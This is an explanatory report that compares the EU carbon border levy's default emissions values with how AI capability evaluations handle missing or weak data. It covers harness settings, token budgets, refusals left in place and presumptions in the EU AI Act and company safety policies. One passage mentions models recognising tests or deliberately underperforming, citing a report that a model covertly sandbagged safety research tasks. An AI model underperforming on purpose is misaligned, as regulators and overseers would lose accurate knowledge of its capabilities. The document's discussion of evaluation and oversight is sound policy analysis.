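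Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal on this proposal on 1 December 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), the deal strengthens powers against circumvention and, from 2028, extends the levy to 417 more products made largely of steel and aluminium. The annual value of the imports the levy covers would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

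### Safety margin or trade barrier?

Importers and exporters object mainly to the size of the values. EUROMETAL's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn* reported importers' estimates, based on a leaked draft, that defaults could add almost €300 to the cost of a tonne of steel, compared with €30 to €60 using actual data for steel coil from lower-emission Asian mills. That gap exaggerates the penalty for missing data, because part of it reflects those mills' lower emissions. In EUROMETAL's *CarbonChain*, an official of a carbon-accounting firm said using defaults costs two to four times as much as using actual data, particularly for goods from China, India and South Africa. The firm may benefit if more importers want actual data. But IISD, a think tank with no carbon-accounting business, also describes the defaults as intentionally high in *Navigating EU Carbon Border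 Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) and expects them to increasingly disadvantage exporters without verified data.

The best argument against the high default values is that many exporters cannot yet avoid them. In EUROMETAL's *European steel industry warns CBAM risks ‘structural mismatch’ between rules, reality*, a trade body predicted that hundreds of installations acting in good faith would not be verified in time. A harsh default encourages companies to measure their emissions only if they can get the measurements accepted. The Los Angeles emissions market had the same problem when technical faults delayed the certification of monitors.

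Yalçın Ertan, who chairs an association of Turkish metal exporters, argued in SteelOrbis' *Turkish steel sector* (2026) that the defaults do not reflect Turkey's low-carbon production and distort competition. If the Turkish average is wrong, the government can send the Commission better data. If the average is right but one mill is cleaner, the mill can have its own emissions verified. The complaint is therefore strongest while verifiers are scarce. The same is true of a similar warning to American steel exporters in the law firm O'Melveny's briefing *How the EU's New Default Emissions Values Under CBAM Impact US Exporters* (2026).

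Some analysts think the values also serve to protect European industry. One told S&P Global that the steel mark-ups protect European competitiveness and that EU steelmakers had wanted the highest defaults. In EUROMETAL's account of the revisions, the process also seemed to favour the steelmakers. EUROMETAL represents European distributors, who buy imported steel, so it has an interest in low defaults, but the details support the suspicion. The Commission looked for higher values only where a country had a significant share of imports. An understated default would also hide the most emissions there, so the 3% test is consistent with either motive. The refusal to adopt a 90th percentile below the original figure is stronger evidence of protection, because an effort to find the most accurate value would have moved defaults in both directions.

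Politicians have openly stated the levy's industrial purpose. Silva (2026), in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, quotes the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, as promising "a fairer playing field for European industry". Parliament's lead negotiator, Mohammed Chahim, said the aim was for exporters to pay the same carbon price as European producers. A well-chosen default serves that aim by stopping dirty plants from paying too little. A default that is too high charges foreign producers' customers for emissions that never occurred, which benefits European producers.

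The Commission defends the mark-ups as proportionate and necessary. It argues that the levy would fail if importers could declare less than their goods emitted, so the defaults have to err upwards. It points to the gradual phase-in and the lower rate for fertilisers, and it must revise the values by December 2027. Importers' freedom to use actual data supports this defence better than any of those concessions, because a high default does little harm to a producer that can easily disprove it.

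Imported electricity shows the effect of making it too hard to replace a default with actual emissions. The default for electricity reflects only power from fossil fuels, and importers can use actual emissions only if they meet conditions on contracts, grid connections and transmission capacity. The Commission acknowledged in its proposal that these conditions were very hard to meet and that the default could overstate emissions from countries with relatively clean power. As a result, the rules discouraged trade in clean electricity and gave foreign producers little reason to cut emissions. The Commission proposed to include all sources of power in the default and relax the conditions, and the December deal also revises the method.

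Accurate data can also defeat the levy's purpose. Sandbag's *Position Paper on CBAM amendment* (2026) calls the current defaults punitive but warns that verified figures can miss an import's wider effect on emissions in the country that made it. If the country with four steel plants sends the EU only steel from the two cleaner ones and sells the rest elsewhere, every declaration is correct but no plant has cut its emissions. Sandbag wants to let importers opt in to what it calls systematic default values. Applying a single country average to every import would remove the gain from sending the cleanest steel to Europe, but a clean plant would no longer benefit from its lower emissions.

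## What counts as missing data in AI capability testing

Under the border levy, an importer either has a verified emissions figure or uses the default. An AI regulator would find it harder to tell when data are missing, because a developer can publish a test score and still leave the model's real ability unknown.

A capability evaluation is useful to a regulator only if it covers the hazard in question, tests the model that people will use and elicits what that model can do. The evaluation may be absent because the developer ran or published none. It may be incomplete because the testers skipped a hazard, tested an earlier version or ran out of time. It may also be poorly elicited because they gave the model weak tools, left its refusals in place or stopped it too soon. In emissions reporting, these gaps are like a plant that files no report, one that loses a month's coal samples, and one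 whose scale reads too low.

### Models with no published evaluation

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. It explained that the model was not at the frontier. About three weeks earlier, Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. Google said it had already tested the model for safety, but it did not publish a model card until mid-April.

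Google's delay resembles the late emissions reports for which European authorities use the operator's own data. A regulator with the power to see Google's test records could have used them in the same way. Without that power, nobody outside the company can tell whether a report is late or the test never happened.

OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing is harder to accept as a general rule. A weaker model may well need less testing, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Small European installations are allowed to measure their emissions less precisely than large ones, but they normally still have to report them.

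A company can also use a model internally for months, to write code or run research, before a release leads anyone to expect a report. Such a model may be more capable than any the public can use. Companies can choose to disclose something about these models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic did so. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders may not know the model exists.

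Governments have sometimes delayed a model's release so that missing capability data could be collected. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The public got the model on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities. If testing comes before general access, a missing result delays the developer instead of exposing the public to untested capabilities.

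### Evaluations that cover only part of the hazard

A model's score on hacking tasks is very weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer lists the hazards it tested, readers can easily see which ones are missing.

An outdated test is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update a model after outside testing without having it tested again. Newer models do better on average, so an old result will usually understate the new version's capabilities, but it doesn't set a minimum for every task. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by the British AI Security Institute, found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

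Outside testers can also run short of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 over a relatively short period. Testers with little time can report what the model did, but they have less chance to find out why it failed a task or to try again with better tools.

A test that runs to its end can still leave a hazard unmeasured. AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through "Cooling Tower", a simulated network built to test attacks on the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial ones, so AISI warned that its failure to finish does not necessarily show that it is bad at industrial attacks.

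Suppose a model gets through the ordinary systems in 5% of its runs and, once through, takes over the industrial controls 80% of the time. It would succeed in 4% of complete runs, so a tester who ran it ten times would record zero successes about two times in three. But the model would succeed 80% of the time for an attacker who already had access to the industrial network. Testers could measure the second stage by starting some runs inside that network.

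### How one model gets two scores

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model without further large-scale training, and expressed each gain as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. More recently, testers have measured such gains directly by running one model under two setups. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI agent has to discover by playing. The games require a model to explore, plan and remember over many steps, as a long cyberattack does, although the benchmark doesn't measure anything hazardous.

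OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves.

1. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had lost the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
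2. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. In a long game, the model therefore lost its early moves as well.

OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The new harness kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced the older material with a summary (compaction). On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens (short pieces of text). It spent less time thinking before each move and stuck to its strategies for longer.

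OpenAI has an interest in high scores and sells the interface it recommends. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since published its own comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It covers a newer model at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its reasoning and uses compaction.

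| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

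The setup adds 36 points over the standard one at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. A tester who used the standard setup at low effort would have published a score of 17.5% for a model capable of at least 98%. The standard setup also cost more at every effort level. The tester could not have guessed which effort setting was too weak, because the standard setup scored lower with a little reasoning than with none.

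The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The gap for OpenAI's model shrank from 36 or 37 points to 30 between the two versions, but this doesn't mean that elicitation matters less for the newer one, because a score capped at 100% can't reflect any further ability that the adapted setup draws out.

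ARC Prize publishes both numbers because the standard setup compares companies' models under identical conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted setup is more relevant to hazardous capabilities, since an attacker has no reason to use a model in a way that makes it forget its plans. Stronger tools can increase a model's capabilities further. When testers gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solver and planning software for the games.

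### Stopping the test too early

Most tests of AI agents stop each run after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's researchers raised that limit for several models and measured how the results changed. They express hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

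AISI found that agents need more computation for tasks that take people longer, both in its own hacking tasks and in METR's software tasks. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that would matter most in a real attack. One simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

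With extra tokens, an agent can keep working on one attempt, where it may notice and fix its mistakes, or make several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, with ten attempts and about 92% with fifty. A tester who allows one attempt would probably record a failure.

In an earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI found that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

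AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is an average gain of about 5.4 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings in tokens. At that rate, the model would score about 17% at 10 million tokens. If a company's threshold were 20%, a tester with a budget of 10 million tokens would clear a model that exceeds the threshold at 50 million.

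The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models from the year before the July study, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A company that keeps the same token cap for every model will therefore understate each new model's ability by more than the last one's.

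Extra computation helps more on some tests than others. In AISI's tests, every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found continued gains on hard mathematics, command-line tasks and an academic exam, but weaker gains on some other benchmarks. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a small budget would distort the results of a hacking test more than those of a test of biological advice, where a model cannot easily check its answer.

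*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) is more sceptical. Across ten leading models, it found that longer runs eventually stopped helping, and that separate attempts helped less than they could have because the models were poor at recognising their own correct answers. The second limit matters less for some attackers than it did in the study. Someone trying to break into a server doesn't need the model to judge which attempt worked, because they can see whether they gained access.

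*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a later study, supports a middle position. It rated four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. All four systems kept improving throughout the range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank.

The study compares this with the gain from starting again. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins at odds of 10 to 1. Spending ten times the tokens on fresh attempts therefore always adds 400 points. Once a long run gains less than that, a tester does better to start new attempts than to extend the old one. A badly divided budget can thus understate a model's capability even when the total is large.

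### Refusals left in place

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If testers leave that training in place, a model that knows how to do something harmful can get a low score because it declines to answer. The score may be a fair guide to what an ordinary user will get from the model, but it understates what the model can do for someone who gets around the refusals. The difference is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

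*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures the difference that refusals make to a model's effective dangerous capability, which it calculates by multiplying how often the model responds to dangerous questions by how well it answers harmless questions that require similar knowledge. A model that answers 5% of dangerous questions and gets 60% of the harmless ones right would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. If someone removes the refusals and the model answers 95% of dangerous questions, the figure becomes 57%.

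For a smaller model that gets only 30% of the harmless questions right, the same change would raise the figure from 1.5% to 28.5%. The gap is half as wide because there is less knowledge to hide. In the toolkit's results, the gap likewise widens as models get larger. These results come from only two model families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, both with fairly simple safeguards. Scores on the harmless questions may also overstate the danger if models are worse at answering the dangerous ones.

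OpenAI tried to close this gap by testing its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on threat-creation tasks with access to a web browser, and for hacking, they trained it on security challenges. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

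This is much stronger evidence than a test with the refusals in place, because it measures the model as an attacker might modify it. The result still depends on the effort and skill of OpenAI's staff, who could have missed a better method. It also covers only techniques available in August 2025. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep improving it with newer ones, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back.

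### A number where the blank should be

When an emissions monitor breaks, it usually leaves hours with no reading, and the missing-data rules apply to those hours. A weak capability test still produces a percentage, which looks the same as one from a strong test.

ARC Prize's public results table has both missing scores and scores from different setups in its ARC-AGI-3 column. Some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have a dash, which shows that there is no score. GPT-5.6 has 7.78% from the standard setup and GPT-6 has 99.95% from the adapted setup, but nothing beside the numbers shows this difference. As a result, OpenAI's models seem to have gone from near-total failure to near-perfect scores in under two months.

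The real improvement was large, but part of the apparent jump came from the change of setup. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning preserved, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% on the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize released both of Astra's scores on launch day. Even so, the headline number circulated without the other score. ARC Prize says it will label the two setups on its leaderboard from now on.

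American power plants attach a code to every hourly emissions figure to show whether it was measured or substituted. The equivalent for AI would be to describe the test setup next to each score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five fields, calls a capability claim without that information "really just a claim about a testing configuration". AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that some organisations now do so, though not consistently.

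Disclosure would also make changes in published scores easier to understand. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in under three hours, then rose to 83% by the next day. A draft for journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments are normal because it verifies its results before publication. The ARC-AGI-3 change may only reflect a different effort setting, since 98.6% and 99.9% match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively. A reader who saw only one version could not have known that the setting affected the score.

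Even when the test setup is known, someone still has to decide whether it was good enough. Power plants check their monitors every day against gas of known concentration, but AI testers cannot calibrate a test this way because they have no model whose true ability they know in advance. A low score can also mean that a model recognised the test or underperformed on purpose, a possibility that Mowshowitz (2026) treats as a serious concern in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

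Testers can check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the published figure is a minimum. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, so its results there are minimums. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require testers to continue until more computation stops extending the range of tasks a model can solve.

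The check is affordable for individual tasks, but the cost adds up over a full evaluation. In the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000. Some tasks need far more tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. If costs rose in proportion to tokens, the same evaluation with a billion-token limit would cost $200,000.

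A score that has stopped rising may still understate what a model can do. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may stop improving at a low score however many tokens it gets, and a tester could mistake that score for the model's limit. OpenAI found this fault in the ARC-AGI-3 setup only when its staff read the model's attempts and saw it repeatedly working out the same game. A regulator checking whether a score is valid would therefore need the records of the runs as well as the final number, just as a verifier needs a plant's maintenance logs and laboratory results to check its reported emissions.

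## Where AI rules and companies already presume a capability

European law presumes that an AI model is among the most capable in the world if its training used enough computation, and the developer has to prove otherwise. The law mostly uses this presumption to decide who must run tests. Some AI companies have also switched on safeguards against a hazardous capability when their tests gave no clear answer about whether the model had it. Emissions rules instead presume a number when a measurement is missing.

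The legal presumption is in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the developers the Act covers. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet the Act's safety duties and contains a presumption in their favour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own policies. The table compares these with laws in California and New York and a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, none of which contains a presumption about a model.

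| Rule or decision | Trigger | Presumption | Who may rebut it | Evidence needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation above 10^25 operations | The model matches the most advanced ones | The developer | Actual or forecast results showing that it does not | Duties to test the model and reduce its risks |
| EU code of practice | Light test scores no higher than a reference model's | The risk is no greater than the reference model's | No set procedure | Any reasonable ground to think the risk is higher | No outside evaluation needed |
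| Anthropic, May 2025 | No finding that the model is well below a threshold | The model needs the safeguards for that threshold | Anthropic | Its own further tests | Tighter security and limits on use |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Tests that cannot rule out "High" capability | "High" capability in biology | OpenAI | Its own further tests | Safeguards for "High" models |
| Google DeepMind | A score above an alert threshold | A later version may soon reach the critical level | Google DeepMind | Its own further tests | More testing and faster work on safeguards |
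| California and New York laws | None | None | Nobody needs to | None | Developers publish their policies and test summaries |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None | None | Nobody needs to | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | A court may block the model |

### The European computation threshold

The AI Act puts the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, in a class "with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Checking this directly would take a long series of tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law instead presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips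 that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this presumption, the procedure for contesting it or the AI Office's power to test models.

A developer knows how much computation it will use before it knows what the model can do, because it has to reserve the chips. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the computation threshold or learning that it will pass it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large training run begins, so the presumption can apply to a model that does not exist yet.

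With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer and ask for benchmark results and details such as the model's size, training data and expected tools. A developer that notifies before training has no results, so it may offer a forecast based on how performance grows with computation. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again after a substantial change.

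Under the AI Act, a developer cannot rebut the presumption by showing that safeguards such as filters block dangerous requests, although it can use those safeguards to meet its duty to reduce risks. The American power-plant rules are more lenient, since a plant that can prove its scrubber worked during a data gap may report a lower figure straight away. The AI Act treats the model's ability separately from the company's protections, which makes sense if the protections might fail.

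Passing the threshold does not assign the model any particular hazard. An emissions rule that worked this way would treat a plant with a large boiler as a probable large emitter and require it to install a monitor, but the plant's report would contain no emissions figure until the plant took measurements.

The test for leaving the class also depends on what other companies have built. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. Suppose the best models score 40% on a test of hazardous skills one year and 90% two years later. A developer whose new model scores 45% in the later year could argue that it is far from the most advanced, even though it outscores every model the law covered two years earlier. In emissions accounting, by contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide counts no matter how much other plants emit.

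Better training methods can also let capable models fall below the threshold. If developers learn to get the same result with a third of the computation, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations will match an older one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, but the legal presumption won't apply to it. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and it must revise the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

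The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, according to their statement on the AI Act site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. If many more companies train models above 10^25 operations, the presumption will cover developers well behind the leaders, and the Commission will have to judge more claims to be an exception. The Commission has looked for a more direct method, and *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for its Joint Research Centre, proposes one.

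### When the AI Office runs the test

A developer could accept that its model is in the class and then test it badly or not at all. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, from the legal-affairs publication *Lawfare*, describes three escalating powers the AI Office can use in response. It starts by requesting documents. If they are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, and it can then ask the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model.

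The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical terms for its evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This is far more access than most outside evaluators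 had at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found them working with an ordinary user's access.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. An evaluation of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, at up to 50 million tokens an attempt, could use 50 billion tokens. If the developer limited the evaluators to a million tokens a minute, the runs could take about 35 days. Evaluators short of time would cut the token budget, and the score would fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

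When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may also reduce the number of skilled evaluators available, because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

In emissions trading, when a measurement is missing, the national authority records its own estimate and the operator pays for the estimated emissions. The AI Act lets the AI Office obtain a missing measurement but gives it no value to use while it waits. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, that the developer broke the Act. Skipping a required evaluation could count as the breach. It is harder to see how the Commission would show an urgent risk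 from an untested model, unless it could rely on results from similar models.

### Margins and reference models in the code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to judge whether the risks of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model are acceptable before they release it. Under the code, they define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that evaluations may have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, that the model may improve after the evaluation, and that users may get around the safeguards.

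The Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% success on a set of hacking tasks and its model scores 44%. The developer has to decide whether a six-point margin is enough. In AISI's illustration, a larger token budget alone added about 13 points. A signatory has to explain in its safety policy how it judges whether a risk is acceptable, but it still proposes the margin for a model it wants to release. EU operators also propose an x% margin for their own missing data, but they have to satisfy a verifier and an authority.

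The Code is more specific about how to run an evaluation. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as people who might misuse it could, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations, enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find software bugs or refusals that lower the score. A developer that followed these terms would avoid most of the faults that produced misleading scores on ARC-AGI-3.

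The Code still gives no figure for how much effort a misuser could put into elicitation. For security against theft, it describes a non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. AISI paid roughly $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so a budget of that size would buy about 100,000 runs.

Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators. If a developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them. It must then treat the lack of outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is the closest the Code comes to a missing-data rule, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add, so a developer could widen its margin by ten points or by half a point.

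A different provision lets developers fill a gap with results from another model. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk. The new model qualifies if:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
2. it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick but up-to-date benchmarks; and
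3. there is no known difference in its design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

This resembles the fifth EU track, which replaces a lost laboratory value with past records of the same quantity. It sensibly avoids repeating expensive work when the new model is a smaller version of a well-tested one. But the presumption's reliability depends on the reference model. A model can be the reference if it completed the full assessment, or if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that had only thin testing in early 2025 could therefore be the reference for a later one.

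Quick benchmarks can also miss differences that appear only when models get more tokens. Suppose two models both score 20% on a quick test with 2 million tokens per task, but with 50 million the older one reaches 25% and the newer one 45%. This is a realistic problem because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. The Code tries to deal with it by requiring a "sufficiently wide" safety margin in the comparison, and by giving a developer six months to find another reference or complete the full assessment if the original reference loses its status.

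Some companies' policies also include a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets the company consider relaxing its own limits if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. At a July 2026 meeting of signatories, the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Without that restriction, one developer's untested release could loosen the rules for all the others.

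### Companies that acted before the answer was clear

Anthropic came closest to the emissions rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 meant training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 added protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 applied if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty alone was therefore enough to require the ASL-3 safeguards.

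The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 could do this, but its accompanying report notes that the model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 provisionally. It could do so quickly because it had begun preparing the protections in advance, partly to have time to refine them.

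Test results also expired under the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic ran a full set of tests when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold or after six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so doubling both the chips and the training efficiency would trigger the tests. American power plants similarly lose the right to rely on their monitors when they miss a test deadline. The important difference is that Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, decided what the results meant.

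Anthropic never had to settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections before releasing newer models. It kept ASL-3 on the larger models that followed, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025 after testing had ruled out the need for more. The Haiku decision shows that testing can rebut a presumed capability, though in this case for a less capable model. For the most capable models, a more powerful successor usually arrives before the uncertainty about the last one is resolved.

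OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI defines "High" capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for "High" anyway. It did the same for GPT-5 the next month, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

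A month later, OpenAI simulated an attacker's retraining of gpt-oss and judged the model to be below "High" instead of presuming the capability. Most of the safeguards it used for ChatGPT agent would not have worked on an open-weight model. The presumption would therefore have been a much greater burden for gpt-oss, which gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to rebut it.

To be cautious, Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold on its early warning tests below each critical capability level it defines. Suppose a model reaches the critical level at a score of 60%, and models typically gain up to 10 points between rounds of testing. An alert threshold of 50% or lower would then flag a model before a later version could pass the critical level unnoticed. If the company tested half as often and models gained 20 points between rounds, the threshold would have to drop to 40%.

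In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the same alert threshold that November, and the company again judged it to be below the critical level. A model can cross an alert threshold only if someone runs the test, so the policy does nothing when the test is missing.

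### A threshold met on expectation

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

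Acting on an expected capability can trigger safeguards sooner than waiting to measure it, which is useful when the capability may arrive between tests. It also leaves unchanged the company's account of its current models, which METR had just challenged. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review the same month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

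METR had access to internal data, so its estimate is more informative than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. As a result, other researchers cannot fully check the estimate.

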